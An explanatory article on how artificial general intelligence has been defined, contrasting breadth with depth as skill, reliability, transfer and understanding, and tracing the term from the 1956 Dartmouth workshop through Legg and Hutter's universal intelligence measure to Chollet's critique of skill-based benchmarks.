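# Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence, and the Difference Between Broad and Deep Competence

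## What "general", "broad" and "deep" mean in this dispute

Most people who use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would accept that it means a machine whose intelligence is general in the way human intelligence is. But they disagree about what makes human intelligence general, and so about what a machine would have to do, or be, to match it. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the claim that AGI has arrived and the claim that it is decades away often rest on much the same evidence.

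AGI is distinct from both narrow AI and superintelligence. Narrow AI means a system built for one kind of task, such as a chess engine, or AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go but did little else. Superintelligence means intelligence well beyond the best humans in nearly every domain. People now often use "superintelligence" and "AGI" interchangeably. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist George Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complaining about this, and Ben Goertzel, one of the pioneers of AGI research, calling the human level "an arbitrary point" on the way to greater intelligence.

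The systems in dispute are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Its developers first train it to predict text. For each passage they give it, the model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a separate program adjusts the connection strengths to make the actual next word more probable. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a professor who "gave the student a lower grade than he", where "deserved" should be probable and "grapes" improbable. Developers then train the model further, partly on human judgments of its replies, to answer questions, reason through problems and carry out tasks.

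People compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, one of the older ones, has over eight thousand school arithmetic problems. Benchmarks become outdated as models improve. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, describes a current index of nine tests on its method page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and lists another fourteen as "legacy". In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation group METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

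A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model can see, remember and use. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede the awkward consequence that the intelligence attributed to a model then varies with its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

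### Breadth and level of performance

Breadth is the range of different kinds of task a system can attempt with some success. How well it performs them is a separate matter. Musser has a convenient pair of examples: a pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate and yet general. (Autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without a user's involvement, is separate again. A designer can set it independently of capability, according to an argument that *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, reports.)

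However, "with some success" doesn't specify how well a system must perform a task for it to count. The same early language model was very broad if clumsy attempts count, but hardly broad at all if only professional work does.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) expressed this mathematically in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. In their opening example, which of two imaginary agents looks more general depends on how the questions are grouped. Both agents take the same 24 pass-or-fail questions, in six tasks of four questions each, and both get 15 right, an average of 0.625. The first agent gets something right on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely, so the second agent's scores vary far more between tasks (a variance of 0.203 against 0.016) and the first looks more general. When the questions are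 sorted by difficulty, however, the second agent is consistently good on easy questions and much worse on hard ones, while the first is inconsistent at every level. The first agent also gets every question in one subject wrong when the questions are regrouped by subject, so it now looks like the specialist.

So they define generality as success on the whole range of tasks up to some level of difficulty. Write ψ(h) for an agent's average success on problems of difficulty h. Capability is the area under that curve:

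Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, over all difficulties from zero upward.

Generality is the reciprocal of the curve's spread. It is highest when the curve stays at 1 up to some difficulty and then drops straight to 0. An assistant that could do every simple task but no hard ones would score very high on generality and low on capability. In real data, one human showed higher generality but lower capability than a computer program on 25 letter-series problems. On a different benchmark, simple learning programs were more general than humans of similar capability.

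All of this depends on the choice of a difficulty scale, which is hard to choose for language models because tasks that are hard for people are often easy for the model, and vice versa. This is usually called jaggedness, or an uneven profile, meaning ability far above the human level in some tasks and far below it in others. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) repeats an attribution of the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Among people, skill at one thing is a fair guide to skill at similar things, but Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that this is not true of these models.

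### Four meanings of "deep"

A common objection to talk of AGI is that language models are broad but shallow, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus puts it in *AGI versus “broad, shallow intelligence”*. Whether the objection is right depends on what "deep" means, and people who discuss it use the word in at least four senses.

Depth, in the sense of skill, is how well a system performs within one domain compared with people. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI grid, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), uses "depth" in this sense. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes the grid as placing AlphaGo at the "virtuoso" level of narrow AI.

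A model can be very good at a task and still fail on its easiest cases. In the 15 puzzle, a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four tray to put them in order. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, wrote out a million solutions as strings of symbols and trained a small language model only on those. The model failed on two of 3,000 new random boards. Bhatia then gave it a board one move away from the solution. It played a few moves, tried to shift a tile that could not move, and lost. It did the same with a board that was already in order, and it gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent. It failed because of the games it was trained on. Random boards are almost always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within twenty moves of the solution, so the million training games most likely included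 none that began so close.

Depth can mean reliability, which is how rarely a system fails at tasks it can usually do. A system can be reliable without being unusually skilled, as a kitchen timer is, since a person with a watch can do the same job. A system can also perform well on average and still be unreliable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error within one system, and users have difficulty telling where the holes are. It cites a field experiment in which AI help substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Burnell and colleagues note that a model can also produce wildly different results when given the same task several times, especially if the task has many steps.

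Depth as transfer is how well a system handles situations unlike those in its training, and how little experience it needs to learn them. A young dog has a fair amount of this depth, since it soon finds the door and the food in a strange house, even though it can't do any human job well. Transfer comes in degrees. The AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes local generalisation, which is success on new examples of a familiar kind, from broad generalisation, which extends to situations that the system's makers did not foresee. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) classes three of its four test levels as local generalisation and the hardest as only a small step toward broad generalisation.

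Reliability and transfer are hard to separate in practice. If the task of Bhatia's model is to solve random boards, the model is very reliable and merely fails to transfer. If the task is to solve the 15 puzzle, the same failure makes the model unreliable at the easiest part. Many arguments about language models are similarly about where the "usual" task ends, because nobody has a clear list of what was in their training.

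Depth, in the sense of understanding, depends on whether answers come from a working model of the subject or from resemblance to earlier text. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, produces its answers from a working model, but it is inaccurate, its gears slip, and it is useless for anything but planets. Few people would say that it understands astronomy, which suggests that this definition is somewhat thin, although it does identify something testable.

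The more familiar problem is a right answer reached for the wrong reason. In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a network from 2018 that distinguished malignant skin lesions from benign ones with high accuracy, in part because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, imagine a student who can defend the answer A only by repeating that it is A. The student may be correct, but a classmate who can cite the theorem and the condition that makes it apply can also justify the answer.

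Researchers disagree about which student a language model resembles. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a network cannot predict text accurately without learning a model of the world that the text describes. Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning have argued that training on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. The experiment in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* used an artificial task in which a final answer depends on five intermediate sums. A network trained on the final answers learned a patchy version of the sums, and this patchiness explained some but not all of its failures. The disagreement may have no single answer, because a network can have a partial model of its subject, or have a model and fail to use it.

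### One comparison, several verdicts

Four cases side by side show how far the columns diverge. The entries for the language model describe the leading systems of late 2026.

| | Breadth | Skill | Reliability | Transfer | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic only | Far above any person | Almost perfect | None | Exact rules of arithmetic, nothing else |
| Chess engine | One game | Above the best players | Very high | New positions, but no new games | Exact model of the board, nothing else |
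| Language model | Most tasks that text or a computer can carry | Often expert, in places well below | Uneven and hard to predict | Disputed | Disputed |
| Competent adult | Very wide, including physical work | Ordinary in most things, expert in a few | Fair, with slips that the person often notices | Strong, from little experience | Good in familiar subjects |

There is some evidence that models can transfer skills to new tasks, though it is disputed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions for this exist. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the keys, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked on the first try. This looks like transfer, although a sceptic can answer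 that the model had seen an enormous amount of other code. When Mollick asked for a website that would make a notoriously hard literature course enjoyable, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not detect the problem. He thinks the remaining gaps are in taste and judgment, and no longer in simple errors.

The adult is reliable largely because adults notice their own weak spots. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) contrasts people, who work around their weak spots, with a coding agent that kept failing at a chess endgame task even though it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked its positions. The example is from early 2026, and newer agents may do better.

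The table's columns can serve as tests of "general". If the test is breadth alone, the language model passed years ago; Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that AGI came with the mastery of language. If the test also requires expert skill, the model almost passes. Mollick's working definition is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer, and he thinks Fable 5.2 falls a little short of it. The competent adult in the bottom row falls far short, because nobody is an expert at most things.

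A different objection concerns reliability. Since 2022, Marcus has defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability" at least comparable to that of humans, and he argued that the models of 2025 did not meet this definition. Reliability cannot be the only test, because a calculator would then score higher than any person.

On transfer, Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer whom Musser interviewed, objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, goes further and calls a system narrow whenever a human has to adapt it to changed circumstances. By this standard, a model that needs new prompts or retraining is narrow no matter how many tasks it covers. Wang and Ji require something close to understanding, so they consider wide ability without depth only imitation, even if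 the system can do more tasks.

Published definitions of AGI can be grouped by what they measure. Task definitions count the things a system can do at a human level. Learning definitions measure how efficiently it picks up new skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes Chollet's term for this, "skill-acquisition efficiency". Faculty definitions list the abilities of the human mind and require a machine to have them all. Burnell and colleagues list ten, including memory, attention and social cognition. Economic definitions count the paid work a system could do in place of people. Kriuk groups definitions differently, leaving out economic value and adding a family based on a single underlying mechanism, such as a world model.

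Aguilera Briones, working alone, used several families of AGI definitions and evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under the task definition but failed under the learning definition and under a faculty definition that takes its list from human intelligence testing. It could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that the systems had replaced workers.

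## How the term artificial general intelligence came about, 1956 to 2008

The founders of AI research never used the phrase "artificial general intelligence", but their aim was general. In the summer of 1956, a small group met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for the workshop that gave the field its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) based the project on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted ten people to spend two months working out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems that summer. They thought the main obstacle was writing programs,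 more than the speed or memory of computers. The proposal contains no test for success, so it left the field's aim undefined.

A year later Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon produced the General Problem Solver (GPS). The textbook chapter *GPS* presents the idea as a single program that could solve any suitably described problem. Simon announced that there were now machines "that think, that learn and create".

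GPS worked by means-ends analysis. It compared the present state of a problem with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked up an action that reduces that kind of difference. If the action wasn't possible yet, GPS set a subgoal of reaching a state where it was, and applied the same procedure to that subgoal. Nothing in this procedure is specific to logic or to any puzzle. John McCarthy, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, credited GPS in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986) with being the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the particular subject.

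GPS needs "a suitable description" of a problem before it can start, and *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists five things that someone must supply. In one old puzzle, for example, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone has to give GPS a way to recognise the finished state, a vocabulary for describing positions, the list of permitted crossings, the kinds of difference between positions that matter, and a table of which crossings reduce which differences. The program then does only the search. A person who finds the puzzle in a magazine does this preparation themselves, usually without noticing.

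Simon and Newell argued that if preparing a problem were the real problem solving, a person who faced a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem, because the preparation would carry over to the rest. Their argument shows that search is real work, but not that a program which can only search is general. Simon conceded that people spend much of their effort on giving problems a structure, though he saw no reason to think that AI needed new kinds of process to do the same. McCarthy was less hopeful. He thought GPS failed as a general problem solver because problems don't usually come as one expression to turn into another, and because rules for transforming expressions can't easily capture most of the knowledge that people use.

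McCarthy had already come close to the modern name. In an August 1971 draft of his Turing Award lecture, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, he called for "a general artificial intelligence that can tackle any problem doable by a human". He never published the lecture, and when he returned to the subject in 1986, he judged the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever". One symptom was that a small addition to the idea of a program often forced its programmers to rewrite everything, starting with the data structures.

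### Expert systems and brittleness

In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the early 1970s funding agencies lost patience with such promises and pressed researchers for useful applications, and much of the field gave up on general methods. The most successful applications were expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge of one subject, typically as if-then rules.

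Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, argue that the approach worked so well because a program's high performance comes mainly from the specific knowledge it has, while clever general reasoning adds comparatively little. Their evidence includes Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. For one chemical formula, the geometry of space alone allowed 42,867,912 candidate structures. Knowledge of how many bonds each kind of atom forms cut these to about 15 million. Rules for interpreting a mass spectrograph reduced them to 1.3 million, and basic chemistry to 1.1 million. Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data then left only one. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that many useful jobs required only 50 to 1,000 rules for basic competence.

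MYCIN, which advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, shows both what these systems could do and where they failed. McCarthy (1983) reports in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that when doctors used MYCIN as its designers intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But if a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then. A physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but did not represent illness or death.

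McCarthy called such systems brittle, meaning they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually didn't recognise their own limitations. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) used the word in *CYC* for software that fails on problems its builders did not foresee. Lenat and Feigenbaum pictured an expert system standing on a high plateau of competence and falling off a cliff at the edge. They imagined a skin disease program examining a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnosing measles. People also fail at the edge of what they know, but their plateau is much broader and the fall is gentler. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, then what she knows about leaks in water pipes, and finally switching the device off and on or hitting it.

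This was an early criticism of narrow systems as shallow. MYCIN had depth as skill but not depth as transfer. It also lacked something closer to understanding, which McCarthy illustrates with canned food. A sealed can is sterile once no living bacteria remain inside. Systems like MYCIN could apply this rule only to particular bacteria, one by one. They could not work out that heating a sealed can sterilises it, because that requires a conclusion about all the bacteria inside, however many there are.

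Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed breadth as the cure. Their Breadth Hypothesis is that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations often requires a system to fall back on increasingly general knowledge, or to draw analogies with distant subjects. They admitted that they had less hard evidence for this than for the value of specialist knowledge. Their best evidence came from language. English grammar doesn't indicate that the pen is a corral in "the box is in the pen" and a writing implement in "the ink is in the pen", so a reader has to know about boxes, ink and pens. They guessed that writers take for granted hundreds of thousands of such facts, perhaps a few million. Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, aimed to enter this common knowledge into a machine by hand.

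McCarthy agreed that common sense was needed but doubted that adding facts would be enough to provide it. Suppose a programmer enters the rule that birds can fly. Penguins and dead birds are exceptions, and McCarthy points out that birds with their feet encased in concrete are too. Nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. He also gave Lenat and Feigenbaum the example of a program that has plenty of information about horses and about children's birthday parties, but none that connects them. If someone suggests bringing a horse to the party to give rides, the program has to work out whether the horse suits the children's ages and what to do about any children who are frightened.

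Language models have since learned from text much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff tried to write down. They can interpret sentences about pens, and they would recommend fluids for cholera. This partly vindicates the Breadth Hypothesis, since the models are far less brittle than MYCIN was. But they still have unexpected gaps in their competence, so broad knowledge was at most part of the solution to brittleness. The modern objection is therefore that these systems lack depth despite their breadth.

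### The AI effect

AI researchers complained that their successes never seemed to count. People tend to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This is called the AI effect, and it is usually summarised as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", a line that goes back to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems of AI, but most people now think of them as ordinary phone features. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute force and understood nothing.

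Because of this effect, people gave AI's successes other names, and the field could look like a permanent failure even while its products spread. The effect also explains a bad argument that the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002, in which people dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand how it works. If the Dartmouth conjecture is right, every feature of intelligence, including human intelligence, can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, so the same argument would dismiss people too.

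However, there are also good reasons to drop a test. Chess looked like a sign of general intelligence because a person who plays it well can also do many other things. Deep Blue could not, so its victory over Kasparov in 1997 was evidence that chess is a poor sign of general intelligence in machines, and a good reason to stop using it as a test. Some people did not need to change their minds. McCarthy remarked in 1983 that none of the chess programs of the day had any common sense, and he gave chess as an example of what a program can do without it.

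The AI effect is a claim about how people's standards move. It does not by itself refute a sceptic, who may have changed standards and still be right about the machine. It does count against someone who promised to accept a particular achievement as proof and then refused to, or who never names an achievement that would be enough. It is fair to check whether the sceptic stated the standard beforehand. Marcus, for example, published his definition of AGI in 2022, before the models he later judged by it existed.

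### A new name for the old goal

By the 1990s AI researchers had a reputation for promising more than they delivered, and many avoided mentioning human-level intelligence. They worked on separate problems, such as speech recognition, where they could verify the results and sell them. "AI" came to mean mostly this work, so researchers who still shared the Dartmouth group's goal had no word for it. The term "strong AI" was available, but some philosophers reserve it for machines with conscious minds, which is a different issue.

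Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security that considered what fully automated military production and operations would mean. He meant machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and fit for almost any industrial or military task that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Hardly anyone took up the term, but Gubrud's definition, like the economic definitions that came later, is as much about usefulness as about intelligence.

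Around 2002 a different group independently came up with the same phrase. Ben Goertzel was editing a collection of papers with Cassio Pennachin and wanted to call it "Real AI", but he expected that title to annoy other AI researchers by implying that their work wasn't real AI. He asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel at a start-up called Webmind and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel has said he didn't love it but liked the other suggestions less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

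A small research community formed around the term. Goertzel and others held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. The book came out in 2007 with Legg's phrase as its title, and the first conference on artificial general intelligence took place in Memphis in March 2008.

Goertzel and Pennachin meant a system that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new ones its makers did not know about when they built it. Goertzel later emphasised strong generalisation, the ability to apply what a system has learned from experience to very different situations. A program with ten thousand separately written skills would be broad but not general in this sense, because programmers would have to write any new skill it needed. McCarthy had complained of much the same problem.

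For the founders, "general" included depth, meaning the ability to transfer what had been learned. They would not have called a system AGI if it lacked this ability, however many tasks it covered. Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the mastery of language, uses the term more loosely than they did. The founders did not agree on everything, though. Pei Wang, another organiser of the early meetings, defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, which involves no comparison with humans. Legg later worked on a mathematical definition.

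### The coffee test and the robot student

The best-known test of machine intelligence was by then half a century old. In Alan Turing's test of 1950, a judge converses in writing with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test is a poor measure of transfer because a machine can pass by hiding what it can't do. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman convinced a third of its judges that it was human by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, who wouldn't be expected to have wide knowledge or perfect English. Language models need less of a disguise to pass. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations, though five minutes still gives a judge little chance to find out whether the machine can learn anything.

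Goertzel and his colleagues favoured tests that required a machine to cope with something new. One of these, the coffee test, comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A robot must enter an ordinary American home it has never seen, find the coffee machine, coffee and a mug, add water, and work out which buttons to push. The home must be unfamiliar because each step is easy to program for a known kitchen. Robots have since done parts of the test. In January 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid that had learned to run a Keurig coffee machine from video demonstrations, and in 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh described a robot arm that made coffee on spoken request and adjusted when things in the kitchen moved. Neither robot began by entering an unfamiliar home. One can also object that the test is too strict, since a paralysed person would fail it despite clearly having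 general intelligence.

In Goertzel's robot student test, a machine enrols at a university, takes the same classes in the same way as human students, and earns a degree. The test is meant to rule out a system prepared for one exam, because a degree takes years and covers many subjects, with teachers who explain things differently and projects that no one has set before. Nils Nilsson's employment test of 2005 is similar but uses jobs instead of courses. Goertzel was thinking of a machine that would arrive knowing little and learn from its teachers. A language model has already been trained on most of the textbooks, so its degree would be weaker evidence of learning than a human's.

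Some members of the community, including Sam Adams, later proposed testing systems on a wide range of video games, some of which the developers would not know until the test began. Developers then could not prepare a system for those particular games, although they could still prepare it for games in general.

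## Two mathematical definitions, 2007 to 2019

Shane Legg, who had suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence", also tried to define intelligence with a formula. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condensed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It then expressed each part of that sentence mathematically. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, objected that ability is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can achieve it with enough data. He proposed a formula for how efficiently a system learns.

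### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter define an agent as anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a program, a person or a rat. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. The reward sets the goal, as a treat does for a dog that can't follow spoken instructions.

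An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, with simple environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
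- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many of two coins will land heads. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so the total reward can't exceed 1. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its V is 0.5. An agent that always guesses two heads has a V of 0.25. If the coins are biased, a good agent has to notice this and change its guess, and it loses some reward before it does.

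K is Kolmogorov complexity, which computer scientists define as the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure all lengths on a single idealised computer, the "reference machine".

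There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. One polynomial also fits these four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. If simple environments count for more, agents that prefer simple explanations will do better on average.

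More intelligent agents will not do better every time. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if the player answers yes and pockets it if the answer is no. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player answers yes, and in this game the man then shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have survived. Legg and Hutter therefore score an agent across all environments, and luck in any one of them counts for little.

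The weights matter a great deal. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. One agent gets a perfect score in the simplest and zero in the others, while another scores 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
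| Universal intelligence | | | 0.25 | about 0.244 |

The specialist narrowly wins. The generalist would need about 0.615 in every environment to tie. If the three environments had equal weights of one third, the generalist would win by 0.6 to 0.33. If the specialist were perfect in environment C instead of A, its score would be only 0.03. So the formula gives a specialist a low score when its speciality is complex, but it doesn't favour breadth as such.

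The chess computer Deep Blue is a specialist of this kind. It can only play chess, which has a tiny weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter told the magazine The World of Intelligence (2005) that Deep Blue would get a very weak score. They rank it below a simple program that records which action has worked best after each observation, chooses that action nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random.

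This table-keeper has limits, and Legg and Hutter describe a series of better agents, each with a higher score. In a game that gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one, the table-keeper can't find the pattern, but an agent that remembers two rounds can. In a game with a playground slide, the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then get a much larger one on the way down. An agent has to look two steps ahead to see that climbing is better.

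AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had already defined, is at the top of the scale. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. No computer can run it. Legg and Hutter didn't know where a human would come on the scale. Much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, so they thought people might not score much higher than some learning programs. This is surprising for a definition of general intelligence, but they wanted a scale that applies to all agents, with human intelligence as a special case.

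### Who chooses the weights

The most obvious difficulty is that nobody can calculate the score. No program can compute K for every environment, because there is no general way to tell whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually produce the right output.

Legg and Hutter reply that they offer a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity that would allow a shorter description, and no finite set of checks can confirm that a sequence is random. But if they defined randomness as passing certain checks, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passes them all. This is a good defence of the definition as an account of what intelligence is, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether a particular machine is intelligent.

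One can get a usable test by trying the agent in a random sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure. Legg and Hutter suggest one by the mathematician Leonid Levin that counts both a program's length and its running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure to grade questions in a test of letter series. The series a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g, has a complexity of 12 because it interleaves two simpler series. Legg and Joel Veness later wrote *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

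Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed an "anytime" test. An examiner can stop it at any moment, and the estimate becomes more accurate the longer it runs, as New Atlas explained. They meant it to suit animals, people and machines at any level of intelligence and any speed. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a prototype on people and on a simple learning program. The two got similar scores, so the prototype missed most of the difference between them.

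The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. Moving from one machine to another changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. A few hundred extra bits make no difference to a file with a complexity of a billion bits, but the weights are powers of two, so a shift of ten bits can multiply or divide a weight by 1,024. In the example with three environments, just swapping the weights of A and B would lower the specialist's score from 0.25 to 0.125 and leave the generalist's unchanged.

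Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as one likes, given a suitable reference machine. They take any fixed behaviour that a program can follow, such as never doing anything, and construct a reference machine that gives almost all the weight to one environment. In that environment, while the agent keeps to the fixed behaviour, it receives the same observations and rewards as it would from an ordinary mixture of environments. The first time it does anything else, its reward drops to zero forever.

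AIXI can also score close to zero on the measure. It has to make some first move, so one can choose a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which that move leads to zero reward forever and every other first move leads to full reward. Almost any other agent then does better than AIXI. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", a considerable concession from Hutter, who co-proposed it.

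Legg and Hutter had admitted in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents ranked, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the rigged machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how short a program each needs to imitate the others, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to accept only machines that a trusted machine can imitate with a short program, and vice versa, though someone would still have to choose the trusted machine.

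A rigged machine may not look very strange by this standard. Suppose it keeps AIXI to a fixed behaviour unless the expected reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum. By Leike and Hutter's bound, this machine needs at most ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, although the ordinary one can need many more to imitate it.

Some choices of weights are still more reasonable than others, just as some decisions about how much algebra should count for in a school exam are better than others. But Legg and Hutter had hoped mathematics alone would settle the choice, and Leike and Hutter's result shows that it can't.

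Researchers also disagree about whether simplicity should decide the weights at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor. Simplicity is certainly a poor guide to difficulty, as Legg and Hutter themselves point out, because an enormously complex environment can give the full reward whatever the agent does. They keep complexity because Occam's razor concerns how simple an explanation of the environment is, not how easy it is to get the reward. As a result, success in a simple but difficult environment counts for more than success in a complex but easy one, which seems right, but success at something both complex and difficult, such as running a hospital, counts for almost nothing.

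### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, begins by criticizing how AI researchers measure progress. He argues that a high score at a task shows very little about a system unless one also knows how the system became so good. Developers can produce skill at a task by building in their own knowledge of it, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying a practically unlimited amount of training data.

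His clearest illustration is a program that plays a video game using a large table of situations, with a good action listed for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and takes the action listed there. With enough entries, such a program could play any game for which its developers can generate unlimited data. Adding entries improves its play but not its ability to handle situations unlike those in the table.

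A real case was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found strategies within days that beat it reliably. It played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Five had great depth in the sense of skill, but it was weak in reliability and transfer.

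The same reasoning explains why chess was a poor test of machine intelligence. A person has to learn the game, but a chess program's programmers did the learning for it. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof. In his view, the only skill that can prove a machine is intelligent is learning new skills over a broad range of tasks.
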